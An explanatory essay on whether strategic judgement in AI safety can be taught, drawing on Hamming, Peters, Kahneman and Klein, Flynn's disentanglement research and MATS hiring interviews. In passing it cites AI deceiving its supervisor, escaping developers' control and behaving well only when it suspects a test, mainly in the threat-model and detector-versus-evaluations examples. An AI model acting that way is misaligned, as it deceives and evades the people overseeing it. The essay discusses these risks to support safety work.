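# Training and education for strategic work in AI safety

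## What training, education and strategic questions mean

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of the work is technical, such as writing code, running experiments on AI models and measuring what the models do. Other people in the field decide what that work should aim at. They judge which dangers to address first, how much time is left and where money and staff would help most. Several organisations now run reading groups, courses and months-long placements that aim to improve this kind of judgement. Whether anyone can teach it is an open question. Other professions have argued over a similar question for decades, usually as a dispute about training and education.

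### Strategic questions and operational tasks

A strategic question, in AI safety, is a question about what matters and what to do about advanced AI as a whole. Operational technical skill is the ability to carry out defined technical work, such as coding, running experiments and analysing results. A strategic question and an operational task can concern the same subject:

| Strategic question | Operational task on the same subject |
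|---|---|
| When will very capable AI systems arrive? | Run a model on a fixed set of test problems and calculate the share it solves |
| Which way for AI to cause a disaster is the likeliest? | Build a simulated office in which a model could deceive its supervisor, and log how often it does |
| Does a given line of research make AI safer? | Rerun a published experiment from that line and check the statistics |
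| What would a government do in an AI crisis? | Write software that alerts staff when a model opens a forbidden network connection |

A competent colleague can tell whether the result of a task on the right is sound, even when the task would take a good engineer weeks, but nobody can do that for an answer to a question on the left. Someone who predicts the year very capable systems will arrive may wait a long time to find out whether they were right, and even then a lucky guess looks much like good reasoning. The crisis in the last row may never happen, so answers to that question may never be tested. The tasks can still inform the questions. For instance, test scores are evidence about arrival dates, but someone has to decide how much weight to give them.

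The question in the second row is about threat models. In AI safety, a threat model is a specific account of how AI could cause serious harm, including who or what acts, by which steps, and with what damage. In one threat model, a system pursues goals that its developers never intended and escapes their control. In another, a small group uses a perfectly obedient system to help build a biological weapon. Making systems more obedient helps with the first threat but does little about the second, so which projects look useful to a researcher depends largely on their choice of threat model.

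The third row requires a theory of change, the chain of steps through which someone expects a piece of work to improve the outcome. A researcher who designs a test for dangerous chemical knowledge might expect companies to adopt the test, then withhold models that fail it, which would keep that knowledge from people who would misuse it. If companies release those models anyway, the theory of change fails at its second step, even if the test is excellent.

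Strategic judgement is the ability to answer strategic questions well when evidence is thin and the outcome is far off.

### Hamming and Peters on training and education

Richard Hamming, an American mathematician who spent most of his career at Bell Laboratories, later taught the course behind his book *The Art of Doing Science and Engineering* (1997) at the US Naval Postgraduate School. The course was full of mathematics and engineering, but in *Orientation*, his opening lecture, Hamming (1995) called this material illustrative. The real subject was a style of thinking, and he told the class that he was "educating and not training" them. *Hamming on Hamming* (Hamming, 2004), a set of slides for the same session, defines education as what, when and why to do things, and training as how to do them. Either alone is of little use because, in the book's wording, "You need to know both what to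 do and how to do it" (reproduced on the web page *Training and Education*, 2012). Armed forces have a similar maxim.

Hamming used arithmetic to argue for the "what" and the "why". A drunken sailor who takes *n* steps in random directions ends up, on average, at a distance proportional to the square root of *n*. If he heads toward a destination, the distance is proportional to *n*. Over a hundred steps, that is roughly the difference between ten paces and a hundred. Hamming concluded that a person needs a vision of the future, and that having exactly the right goal at every step is secondary. The need for a vision applies to AI safety more easily than the claim that the exact goal is secondary, because a field can also put a lot of steady work into the wrong threat model.

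Hamming followed his own advice and spent a tenth of his time, on Friday afternoons, thinking about where computing was going. He asked what is feasible, what is likely to happen and what would be desirable, and assigned these questions to science, engineering and ethics respectively. Strategic questions about AI tend to mix all three. For example, assessing a treaty that limits the size of AI systems involves asking whether inspectors could verify it, whether governments would sign it and whether the world would be better off if they did. A technical specialist may be able to answer the first question well but not the second. Hamming similarly warned his students that laws, habits, organisational rules and personal egos often hold progress back more than physical limits do.

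The British philosopher R. S. Peters thought that education differs from training because it develops the student's mind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Education*. *Richard Peters and his legacy* (White and White, 2022) recounts that he asked what separates education from teaching, instruction, training and growth in his 1963 inaugural lecture as professor of philosophy of education at the University of London Institute of Education. He answered that education has no ends beyond itself and consists of people already adept at worthwhile activities initiating newcomers into them. He also held that nobody can be both educated and narrowly specialised, a claim that *R. S. Peters and J. H. Newman on the Aims of Education* (2013) connects with his idea that education gives a person a different perspective on things.

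Hamming and Peters would sometimes classify the same course differently. Suppose a student memorises a list of the research areas that a major funder considers most important. This counts as education by Hamming's test, because the student has learned some "what". Peters would probably disagree, because the student sees nothing differently and could not say what to do if the list turned out to be wrong.

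Peters's early account also fits AI safety programmes awkwardly, because those programmes have an aim beyond education, which is to reduce a danger. Peters later loosened his account. Winch (2014), in *Barrow on Liberal Education and Schooling*, reports that Peters came to see education as a preparation for life, through learning or upbringing, and for something that people regard as worthwhile. Winch adds that it has to be worthwhile for someone in someone's view, and that people differ over this. He also argues that liberal, vocational and civic education need not exclude one another. On Peters's later account, a programme can prepare people for a particular job and still educate them.

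Chitty (2009) offers a more practical test in *Initial Teacher Training or Education?*, a talk to a British teachers' union. Training is the right word where a task has "clearly pre-specifiable criteria for right and wrong", while education prepares people for problems that are not yet known. Combining Hamming's and Chitty's accounts, we can define training as instruction and practice aimed at a specified task, where a teacher can recognise good performance and correct bad performance. Education is broad study and experience that aims to equip someone for problems nobody can specify in advance.

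Neither definition refers to time, but Chitty insisted that learning to be a good teacher takes long study, which no short course can replace. He may be right about teachers, but he relied on his own experience and convictions and did not compare teachers who had prepared for different lengths of time. The claim that strategic judgement about AI takes years to acquire does not follow from the meaning of the word "education", so it needs evidence about people.

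### Why one seminar can do both

Chitty himself called education and training "different, but not mutually exclusive", and in practice most courses include both. Peters even counted training as a part of education. *New light on learning* (1967), a Spectator review of a collection that Peters edited, lists his five aspects of becoming educated: training in skills and habits, learning facts, grasping the principles that explain them, thinking critically about both facts and principles, and developing a full awareness, partly through informal conversation.

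Hamming's opening lecture contains a good example of training, though he rejected the word. He wanted students to check large claims with rough calculations, and he used two common ones: that scientific knowledge doubles every 17 years, and that about 90 per cent of all the scientists who ever lived are alive now. If knowledge grows in proportion to the number of scientists, that number also doubles every 17 years. If a scientist's working life lasts *L* years, the share of all scientists who belong to the present is 1 − 2^(−L/17). For that share to be 0.9, *L* must be 17 times the base-2 logarithm of 10, or about 56 years. Hamming had assumed a working life of 55 years, so the two claims are fairly consistent. A teacher can set and mark exercises like this one, but it is harder to mark a student's judgment about which claims are worth an afternoon of checking.

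The same mixture occurs in AI safety. OAISI, a student group at Oxford, ran a reading group called the *Strategy Fellowship* in the autumn of 2024, which took two hours a week for six weeks. It covered forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, threat models, the supply chain for computer chips, the companies' plans, and whether anyone could slow development down. OAISI invited people already working on AI safety who wanted to understand how their work depends on these topics. Its list included "biological anchors", a method that estimates how much computation it would take to train a human-level system by comparing computers with brains and with evolution. A participant can learn to work through such an estimate in an evening, and a tutor can correct the arithmetic. Judging whether to trust the comparison with brains, and deciding what to do with the answer, are different matters. The evening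 could therefore train someone to use the method and begin to educate them about when to trust it and how to act on its results.

### Feedback loops, transfer and tacit knowledge

Three ideas from the study of learning help to explain why some abilities respond to practice faster than others.

A feedback loop is the cycle of making a decision, seeing the result and correcting. It is short when results come in hours and long when they take years. An engineer who changes a line of code and reruns a test completes the loop many times in a week. A funder who backs a new research agenda may wait five years for a result, which will be hard to interpret because the agenda might have failed for lack of good staff or succeeded for reasons the funder never considered.

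When the real task has a long feedback loop, a teacher can set practice on something with a shorter one and hope for transfer, the use in one setting of something learned in another. Transfer is near if the settings are alike and far if they are not. Someone who practises forecasting next quarter's AI test scores needs only near transfer to forecast the following quarter's, but far transfer to judge how a government would act in an emergency. People can fail to transfer what they have learned even between similar settings. The reviewer in The Spectator observed that most bridge players can remember how a squeeze works (a sequence of play that forces an opponent to throw away a card he needs), but only a tiny minority learn to recognise the chance for one during a hand. He noticed the same gap between solving a quadratic equation on the page and solving a problem about a motorist's journey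 that requires one. These were a reviewer's impressions, not the results of an experiment.

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words, and they usually gain it by working alongside others who have it. Hamming told his students that words express some things badly, and he thought style of thinking might be one of them. He therefore called himself a coach and compared the course to learning to paint, where the student begins with fundamentals, serves an apprenticeship and eventually develops a style from other people's influence and native ability. The philosopher Michael Oakeshott, in the collection that the Spectator reviewed, likewise held that a teacher instructs pupils in information but has to "impart" judgement. Researchers often describe research taste, the judgement that guides open-ended research decisions, as tacit too. If strategic judgement is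 also largely tacit, a year working beside a good strategist should teach more than a long reading list. But a mentor who cannot say what good judgement consists of cannot easily show an outsider that he or she has any.

### Who does strategic work, and what a fellowship is

Several kinds of institution deal with strategic questions. Safety teams at AI companies choose which dangers to test for and which lines of research to staff. Research institutes and think tanks study the questions directly, funders answer them implicitly each time they make a grant, and government bodies decide what to ask of the companies. Many people enter this work through a fellowship, a fixed-term and usually paid placement in which a newcomer pursues a project under an experienced mentor. A current example is the *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley,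 California. It runs full-time from September 2026 to February 2027, pays $8,400 a month, and gives each fellow weekly meetings with a senior expert and with a research manager. The mentors' organisations include the research institute Forethought, the policy group AI Policy Network, and the funder Coefficient Giving. Most fellows work on topics close to a mentor's own, and a few pursue independent research, for instance on how to prevent AI from concentrating power in a few hands. Programmes called fellowships vary widely in length, from OAISI's twelve hours of discussion to about a thousand hours for six months of full-time work.

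Constellation reports that over 80 per cent of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. That figure is useful to people who want a job in the field, but it does not measure judgement. For the strategy stream, Constellation looks for people who already know the catastrophic risks well and can handle "difficult and unscoped problems", and it prefers those with experience of setting priorities in research or grantmaking. Fellows who reason well about strategy at the end may already have done so when they started. To find out what a programme taught them, someone would have to test their judgement before and after, compare them with similar people who did not take part, and use questions whose answers arrive soon enough to check, which is seldom true of strategic questions. The question about training is therefore which components of strategic judgement improve with instruction,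 by how much, and how anyone would know.

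## How strategic judgement differs from technical research skill

Technical researchers often have to answer strategic questions in public. After a talk on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, someone in the audience will usually ask whether this work can make advanced AI safe, or whether it matters when some companies ignore safety altogether. The organisers chose the speaker for good experiments, but the audience tends to trust the speaker's answer on strategy about as much as the results on the slides. That trust makes sense only if good experiments and good strategic judgement come from the same ability.

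There are good reasons to think they mostly don't, but these are arguments backed by researchers' accounts of their own work, so they are weaker evidence than a measurement would be.

### What a research record leaves out

The main difference is feedback. An interpretability researcher who is wrong about a model will usually find out within days. The same person may believe for ten years that governments will merge the leading AI projects into one national programme, without anything forcing a correction. Some people who do excellent research because results keep correcting them can therefore have poor strategic judgement for a whole career, and their publication list won't show it.

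Strategic questions also call for knowledge that research groups seldom select for when they hire people to train models and analyse data. Judging whether interpretability will help, for example, requires a view on what future AI systems will be able to do and how they will behave. It also requires a view on which companies can afford to build those systems first, how much speed or revenue those companies would give up for safety, whether a government would step in, and how likely a loss of control is compared with deliberate misuse or an accident.

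A research record is still some evidence of strategic judgement, though writing fast code is hardly any. Someone who knows a technical field can tell when a claim about it is confused and has a rough idea of what a technique might eventually achieve. They also work among people who worry about the same dangers, although colleagues who talk constantly also come to share one another's opinions. A person who has opened up a new line of research more than once has shown they can pursue an ambitious goal through a lot of ambiguity, whereas doing it once might have been luck. Even this is better evidence that someone can reach a goal than that they can pick one that will matter when very capable systems arrive.

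*If you don't feel deeply confused about AGI risk* recounts how a researcher responds when people ask how hard it is to align AI systems (to make them pursue the goals people intend) and how bad an extreme concentration of power would be. The researcher usually replies that these questions are very hard, that working on them is exhausting, and that this is uncomfortable because so much research depends on the answers. The essay recommends working out from first principles why AI is dangerous, until one could reconstruct the argument without appealing to any authority. The exercise should at least show people which steps they have been taking on trust, but it can't show them that the finished argument is right, because a coherent argument can rest on a false premise.

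### Research taste

Research taste covers many decisions, from choosing a problem to choosing the next experiment, and employers in AI safety say they want more of it. Splitting it into four components is useful because people seem to learn them at different speeds.

Intuition is the quick feeling that an experiment is promising, or that an odd result is worth another day of work. A conceptual framework is the explicit knowledge behind such feelings. In interpretability, it includes how a transformer, the design behind most language models, passes information from layer to layer, and what each standard technique can and cannot establish. With a good framework, a researcher can explain a hunch or overrule it. The strategic picture is a sense of what the field has tried, which open questions matter and, in safety research, what would improve the outcome. Conviction keeps someone working through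 months of failure, but researchers tend to develop it well before their judgement is accurate. Newcomers often hold on to a flawed idea and take criticism of it badly, and watching the idea fail may be the best way for them to learn.

Strategic judgement enters research taste through the strategic picture, where feedback is slowest. Some arithmetic with round numbers shows how few lessons that leaves:

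| Decision | Time until the result | Results in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Which experiment to run next | 2 days | about 900 |
| Which project to take on | 6 months | 10 |
| Which research agenda to fund | 5 years | 1 |

Ten results are too few to show whether a researcher has any skill at choosing projects. Suppose one researcher picks the better of two projects 60 per cent of the time, and another only guesses. After ten choices, the guesser has a 38 per cent chance of at least six good picks, so a record of six out of ten barely separates the two. After 900 choices, the skilled researcher should have about 540 good picks and the guesser about 450, with a standard deviation of only 15, so it would be almost impossible to confuse them. Real results are less informative, because this calculation assumes that each one is clear and independent. If a researcher picked all ten projects because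 of the same threat model, the results all depend on whether that model is right, so they count as closer to one result than to ten.

Researchers can develop strategic judgement faster by getting more feedback or by learning more from it. Before asking a mentor which of two experiments to run, a newcomer can predict the mentor's answer and reasoning. If the mentor disagrees, the newcomer can ask why, then summarise the mentor's reasoning until the mentor confirms the summary is accurate. Before starting an experiment, a researcher can write down what they expect to happen, and afterwards work out whether a failure came from bad luck, poor execution or a bad decision. Guessing a paper's results before reading them also provides practice, though journals publish more successes than failures. Starting with projects that give partial results early helps too.

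The mentor is probably the largest source of extra lessons. A learner who predicts the mentor's answers to three questions at a weekly meeting, fifty weeks a year, makes 750 predictions in five years, compared with ten finished projects. But the learner is checking these predictions against the mentor's answers rather than project results. A learner whose mentor chooses projects well picks up years of experience quickly, but one whose mentor has poor strategic views absorbs those just as quickly, and the rising score looks like progress. A mentor's answer is a better substitute for a project result if other experienced researchers would give the same answer, and it's possible to measure how often they would.

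### When intuition becomes reliable

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) gives a more general account of when experience produces good judgement. Its two authors were psychologists. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the errors people make when they judge by instinct, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and others who make good decisions very quickly. They agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that signs visible now go with particular outcomes later, and the person needs long practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those signs. Experienced fire commanders and nurses who care for premature babies meet both conditions. A building usually gives some warning before it collapses, and a baby usually shows subtle signs before an infection becomes obvious. People who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts do not meet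 these conditions.

Faster feedback would solve only part of the problem, because people also need a regular environment to learn from it. Share prices give investors feedback every minute, yet stock pickers don't develop reliable instincts, because the public information they study has little stable connection with later prices. Even if a strategist could learn tomorrow how each of today's decisions about AI will turn out, those lessons would help only if the next decision resembled the last. A government's first response to an AI emergency may resemble very little that came before it.

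Kahneman and Klein also warned that people can feel as sure of a worthless intuition as of a sound one. Expertise is often uneven within a single job. In their example, auditors may be expert at checking hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Similarly, an AI researcher with excellent instincts about experiments may feel just as sure of their instincts about treaties and company boards, even if those are unsound.

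However, Kahneman and Klein were discussing intuition, and a strategist can also write out their reasoning for other people to check. Mathematicians get almost no feedback from experiments but still catch their mistakes, because a colleague can go through a proof line by line. Philosophers and futurists have weaker ways of checking one another and have reached agreement far less often. Most strategic questions about AI are closer to philosophy than to mathematics, but parts of an answer, such as a calculation or the logic of an argument, can be checked as thoroughly as a proof. The lack of feedback is therefore a good reason to distrust a strategist's intuition, but a weaker reason to think that study can't help.

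Feedback can also mislead. In *Educating Intuition* (2001), the psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments, where feedback is plentiful and accurate and people learn the right lessons from experience, from wicked ones, where feedback is missing or distorted and experience can make people confidently wrong. He gave the example of a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before any symptoms appeared. The physician made his diagnoses by feeling patients' tongues, and he went from bed to bed without washing his hands. He was spreading the disease himself, so every new case seemed to prove his skill. His feedback was frequent and fairly quick, but more practice would only have strengthened the mistake.

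People working on AI safety strategy can draw the wrong lessons from the results they see. Funders see how the projects they supported turned out, but rarely learn what the rejected ones would have achieved. A research agenda that attracts citations and new recruits will look successful to its founder whether or not it reduces any danger. If a warning leads a company to fix a fault before it causes an accident, the person who gave the warning looks alarmist because no accident happened.

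People who work on strategy full-time get most of their feedback from readers. *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought maybe* describes the usual pattern at Forethought: read and think, write a reasonably coherent document, collect comments from various people, then write again. The researchers don't run formal experiments. Comments can arrive within days, and they should catch gaps in the reasoning or facts the writer missed. But they are still opinions, and if the readers share the writer's assumptions about how AI will develop, ten rounds of comments could leave those assumptions unchallenged.

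AI developers may have the same difficulty teaching strategy to machines. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* predicts that AI systems' judgement in philosophy and strategic thinking will keep lagging behind their other skills. It proposes that people with good judgement start early on creating training data and tests for this kind of work. That would give a system plenty of feedback, but people would first have to decide which strategic answers deserve high marks, and the quality of the system's judgement could depend on theirs.

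### Social science, access and influence

Interpretability may be unusually poor training for strategists because its feedback is so good. Researchers who study how AI affects society wait longer for results and have to reason about institutions in the meantime. Some people in AI policy think social science in general trains strategic skill better than laboratory work does. It plausibly provides more relevant knowledge, because a political scientist has at least studied how governments behave, but it's less clear that good judgement follows from that knowledge. Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist whose admirers credit him with a strong strategic sense, also made one of the discipline's best-known disputed forecasts, that liberal democracy had won the contest between ideologies for good.

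People who seem to have strategic skill tend to understand politics and power. In March 2025, US officials accidentally added a journalist to a group chat about air strikes on Yemen, and The Atlantic published the messages. Someone who understands politics and power this well could read the transcript and quickly write two pages on who deferred to whom. Good strategists also reason separately about different future scenarios. They can move between the details and the big picture, and they have read widely outside their specialism, which gives them ideas their colleagues lack. They can explain to a politician who has never heard of a graphics processor why the supply of these chips gives governments some control over AI. They can tolerate everyone thinking they are wrong, and they know what the important people in the field currently believe.

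A teacher could set exercises in scenario writing or in explaining chips to politicians, but tolerance of disapproval looks more like temperament than a teachable skill. The description is also somewhat circular, because it starts with people whose judgement the observer already admires. If the observer has picked the wrong people, it describes how to sound like a strategist without having good judgement.

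Knowing what important people believe depends partly on having access to them. Prominent researchers hear confidential information and can get an hour with a company executive, which should improve their strategic views whatever their natural ability, although people also try harder to persuade them. An ordinary reasoner with excellent information may well reach better conclusions than an excellent reasoner with only public information, and no course can give its students the information that comes with a senior job. Someone who understands machine learning can often tell when another person is bluffing about it, and so has a better idea of whom to believe. It also helps to ask researchers whether they put much effort into their strategic views, because many will admit that they don't.

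People in the field disagree over whether political influence is evidence of good judgement. Someone who shaped American export controls on chips, or a national government's AI programme, must have understood what other people wanted and what they would accept. But plenty of influential politicians have been incompetent at everything except gaining influence. An adviser's influence is probably better evidence than a politician's, because a politician's success depends on many things besides judgement. Even so, an adviser can get a bad policy adopted, so influence doesn't show that the adviser's policies were good.

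Noticing an important problem years before others took it seriously may also be evidence of strategic judgement. It amounts to a good forecast, though it wouldn't be counted in a scoring system because nobody had posed the question. Hindsight can distort this evidence, since many people warn about neglected problems and the ones whose problem later became famous are much easier to remember. Forecasting records avoid this difficulty because the questions and probabilities are fixed in advance, but they mostly cover questions that resolve within a few years.

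### Disentanglement research

Carrick Flynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017) is an early attempt to isolate the ability that strategic work requires. When he wrote it, Flynn had been recruiting for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, for over a year and was managing its AI strategy programme. He used the term "disentanglement research" for work in areas where the basic concepts, questions and methods are unclear. A disentangler turns the confusion in these areas into questions that other people can answer. His model of a disentangler was the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The essay is now labelled "No longer endorsed", with no reason given, so it's safest to treat it as a recruiter's view of the field in 2017.

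One of its examples is the question of which paths AI development could plausibly take and how their policy implications differ. AI might improve steadily and piecemeal, as industrial machinery did, or it might jump from roughly present abilities to superhuman ones. Most possibilities lie between these, and researchers who imagined different paths had trouble even explaining them to one another. A good set of scenarios would let people make claims such as "this policy helps in scenarios A and B and does harm in C". Economists, lawyers and forecasters could then test those claims with their ordinary methods. Flynn thought that a little progress on such questions would create work for dozens or hundreds of other people, and that most concrete policy work had to wait for it.

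He also thought the ability was rare and only loosely related to other talents. He had tried the work himself and failed, had watched people he considered much more capable struggle, and knew of no good predictor except past success. He advised beginners to read around, find a topic and "do magic". If he was right, selection matters more than teaching. But his evidence came from a small group early in the field's history, when hardly anyone had practised this work or had a teacher for it. That makes it hard to distinguish people who lack the aptitude from people who have never been taught.

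Flynn believed that good disentanglement is easy to recognise once someone has done it, which seems to contradict the feedback argument. Both claims can be true if readers are recognising clarity rather than correctness. A reader can see that four scenarios are distinct and that they organise a confused debate, but can't see whether any of the four will happen. A tutor could therefore give useful marks for clarity and still know little about a student's ability to reach correct conclusions.

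Critics have also doubted that clear thinking is what AI strategy most lacks. The work depends on governments, companies and universities, which outsiders often misunderstand. If ten clever people with no experience of medicine wrote hypotheses about how hospitals work, a veteran administrator could probably refute most of them in minutes. On this view, a would-be strategist should spend some years inside an institution, even on minor work. Strategists who wait for clarity also miss the feedback that small, reversible policy decisions produce and armchair analysis cannot, and less careful people may make the decisions while they deliberate.

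A simple experiment could test whether disentangling improves with practice. A programme could test its students and a control group before and after some months of instruction. Each time, participants would write two pages on a badly defined question, and several people who are good at this work would mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. The marks would measure clarity more than truth, but they would give programmes data to use instead of Flynn's impression.

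Some parts of strategic work already look like teachable exercises. If either A or B must be true but nobody knows which, a student can work out what follows from each. A student can break a conclusion into premises so that a critic can say exactly which one to reject, or revise a description of an opponent's view until the opponent agrees with it. A student can also look through a plan for the vague step that contains the whole problem, such as "then the company makes the system safe". A tutor can tell whether a student has done any of these exercises properly, but it's much harder to tell whether the student has applied them to the right problem.

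Attempts to teach AI researchers this kind of judgement go back at least ten years. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Anna Salamon*, describes a recommended grant of $111,757 to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on reasoning. CFAR planned to teach 45 promising AI students the thinking skills most relevant to keeping advanced AI aligned with human values, and to stay in touch with them after the workshop. According to the proposal, knowledge of cognitive biases and practice at overcoming them had been crucial to the field's progress. The proposal included no measurements to support this claim, and because it was written before the workshop, it can't show what the students learned.

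Over time CFAR mostly moved away from teaching people to put explicit probabilities on events, and gave more attention to coming up with hypotheses, noticing one's own confusion and communicating half-formed intuitions. These may well be the more important skills for someone facing a confusing problem. But the change made it harder for the teachers to find out whether their teaching worked, because an improvement in noticing confusion is hard to score, while anybody can score a probability once the event has happened.

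### Interpretability or evaluations

Suppose a safety team at an AI company has to choose one project for next year. It could work on interpretability and try to build a detector that reads a model's internal activity and reveals when the model is deceiving its users. Or it could work on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can or will do, and build a set of tests for the company to run before each release. The team leader's decision has several parts, and they call for different kinds of preparation:

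| Part of the decision | Kind | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is each project to produce something usable within a year? | Trainable | Practice at estimating, checked against similar past projects |
| Does a rough detector catch more lies than simply questioning the model? | Trainable | The technical skill to run a two-week pilot |
| What have other teams already built? | Knowledge | Reading and talking to those teams |
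| Would managers delay a release because of a failed test? | Knowledge | Experience of the company, its rivals and the law |
| Is a deceptive system a greater danger than people who misuse an obedient one? | Weighing | Arguments and evidence, neither of them decisive |
| How much is a small chance of a large advance worth, compared with a likely modest one? | Weighing | Nothing that settles it |

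Suppose, for illustration, that the tests have an 80 per cent chance of working and the interpretability-based detector has a 10 per cent chance. The tests are eight times as likely to work, so the two projects have the same expected value if a working detector would be worth eight times as much as working tests. A leader who thinks it would be worth more than that should choose the detector.

Suppose the leader isn't sure about the 10 per cent and thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 20. The break-even value of *V* is 16 at 5 per cent and 4 at 20 per cent. Anywhere in that range, a leader who puts *V* at 3 should choose the tests, and one who puts it at 20 should choose the detector. Better estimating, which a team can practise, can change the decision only for a leader whose *V* falls between 4 and 16.

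Knowledge of the company might change it more. The tests reduce danger only if managers hold back a model that fails. If they would do so one time in four, the expected value of the tests drops from 0.8 to 0.2. The detector's value stays the same, assuming engineers could use it to repair a model without delaying its release. At the original 10 per cent, the break-even *V* then falls from 8 to 2, and the leader who put *V* at 3 should switch to interpretability. A frank conversation with whoever sets the release dates could therefore help the leader more than months of practice with probabilities.

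The remaining quantity, *V*, depends mostly on the threat model. If the main danger is a system that behaves well whenever it suspects a test, the tests will fail exactly when the company needs them, and *V* might be 50. If the main danger is people using an obedient system to build weapons, a detector of deception does little and *V* might be below 1. Study can help the leader see that the decision depends on *V* and learn the best arguments for a high or a low value. Even so, two leaders who agree on every estimate in the table and know the company equally well could disagree about *V*, with one putting it at 2 and the other at 50. Next year's results would show whether the detector worked, but probably not which leader had been right about its value.

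## What employers and research leaders say they lack

In early 2024, AI safety employers mainly wanted people who could run experiments quickly. Few were looking for anyone with new ideas, and most didn't compete for people who were good at choosing between projects, such as a deception detector and a set of release tests, even though every team has to make such choices. By the end of 2025, employers still wanted fast experimenters most, but many expected AI systems to take over much of that work and make good ideas more valuable.

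These findings come from two rounds of interviews by MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) reports the first round, which covered 31 senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists and policy experts. For the second, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. In both rounds, MATS chose the interviewees, withheld their names and summarised their answers, mostly without counts, so readers often can't tell how many people made a claim. MATS also trains the people these employers hire, which gives it a stake in the answers.

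### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

After the first round, yams and colleagues sorted people in technical safety work into three types. Iterators run many experiments and learn quickly from the results. Experienced ones can predict how an experiment will turn out and know what to run next as soon as computers are free. Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link current experiments to theory. Most can run experiments too, but they choose between research agendas using their own understanding of the whole problem. Amplifiers know enough to be useful researchers but do their best work managing people, running projects and communicating.

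Of the three, Connectors depend most on strategic judgement. The match is loose, though, because someone can have an original theory of how neural networks learn and no useful opinion about governments. yams and colleagues ranked what each kind of employer wanted:

| Employer or setting | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
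| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The companies had a long backlog of experiments. Small organisations usually start with one Connector's idea and hire people to pursue it, so they have little use for a second Connector. Funders of independent researchers had plenty of talented applicants and wanted more of them to work on existing agendas. Academics also asked mostly for Iterators, though they valued Connectors more than the companies and small organisations did. One interviewee said that another "big ideas" person would need really good ideas, because many people already offering ideas didn't have good ones.

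Connectors can matter a lot even though employers ask for few of them. In a discussion with readers, one of the report's authors said that many interviewees had asked for about 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. On those numbers, each Connector sets the direction for 30 to 60 other people. One reader objected that asking organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The objection is a good one, because the interviews couldn't cover organisations that Connectors have yet to found. The author replied that the team had deliberately said little about what new organisations would need.

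### How Connectors learn

The three types also develop differently. An engineer from outside the field may need six months or more of extra study to become a useful Iterator, but can contribute while learning. Amplifiers mostly learn from ordinary management jobs. For Connectors, yams and colleagues concluded that "you only get better at reasoning about AI safety by reasoning about AI safety", preferably in conversation with many different people in the field. Interviewees repeatedly said that study and experiments alone weren't enough. Connectors tend to become attached to their early theories, and many of those theories can't yet be tested against data, so they have to rely on other people's criticism where an Iterator would rely on results. Learning this way is difficult because the people worth arguing with are busy and the learner may produce very little for a long time.

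But employers are poorly placed to know whether this is the only way. They meet people who became good Connectors after years of argument, but not those who argued for years without improving, and nobody has offered a comparable group a well-designed course instead. The interviewees also mostly agreed that the reliable way to identify a Connector was to have several experts talk to the person, usually over some weeks. If experts use the same conversations to teach people and to pick out the talented ones, it's very hard to tell how much anyone learned from them.

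### What changed by the end of 2025

Employers' expectations changed most between the two reports. Technical organisations still preferred Iterators, but most of those that MATS interviewed thought Connectors would become more valuable within two years. Some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had completely changed in three years, and teams were moving towards AI agents that build whole software features unaided. Senior engineers got more out of these agents than junior ones because they noticed badly designed code and sent it back, whereas juniors often accepted it and built tangled programs that somebody had to rewrite. Employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical execution, and more research taste, strategic judgement, people skills and ability to direct AI systems.

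This reasoning is plausible, since a team that executes faster gets results from a good agenda sooner and can waste more work on a bad one. But it doesn't explain how newcomers will acquire taste. In the 2024 account, Iterators developed taste by working through many experiments while following the wider debate. A newcomer with AI agents could see many more results each week and learn faster, or could approve results without understanding them, as the junior engineers did with code.

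The meaning of "Connector" also changed. In 2024 it meant someone who links theory with current experiments, but in the later report it means someone who creates entirely new research paradigms, which is much rarer. Teichman told a reader that AI companies now wanted something like a mixture of Connector and Iterator, or at least an Iterator with extreme research taste. He also said that MATS had not formally assessed how the 2024 report held up, though his impression was that its predictions were right in direction. A formal check would have been of little use because the 2024 interviewees made conflicting predictions about future needs. The new prediction is clearer and can be checked at the end of 2027, but someone should define before then what counts as hiring a Connector.

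The biggest constraint on technical organisations was a shortage of senior people to supervise juniors. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, so organisations rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues and hire people who need hardly any supervision. BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, based on conversations with more than ten hiring managers, reports a similar shortage of people who can lead work independently. If Connectors do learn mainly through long conversations with experienced people, the shortage of supervisors also leaves them with too few people to learn from.

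MATS considers research taste, including the ability to set priorities without constant guidance, perhaps the most essential skill and the most elusive one. Some employers said three-month projects were often too short to show whether a researcher could work independently or did well only under close supervision. Employers may also be looking for different things. In *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026), which draws on 25 interviews with organisations and with experienced professionals trying to enter the field, someone who matches candidates with employers described having to screen people for "taste" and "judgment" without a shared definition of either. An employer who hasn't defined taste can easily mistake shared opinions for it.

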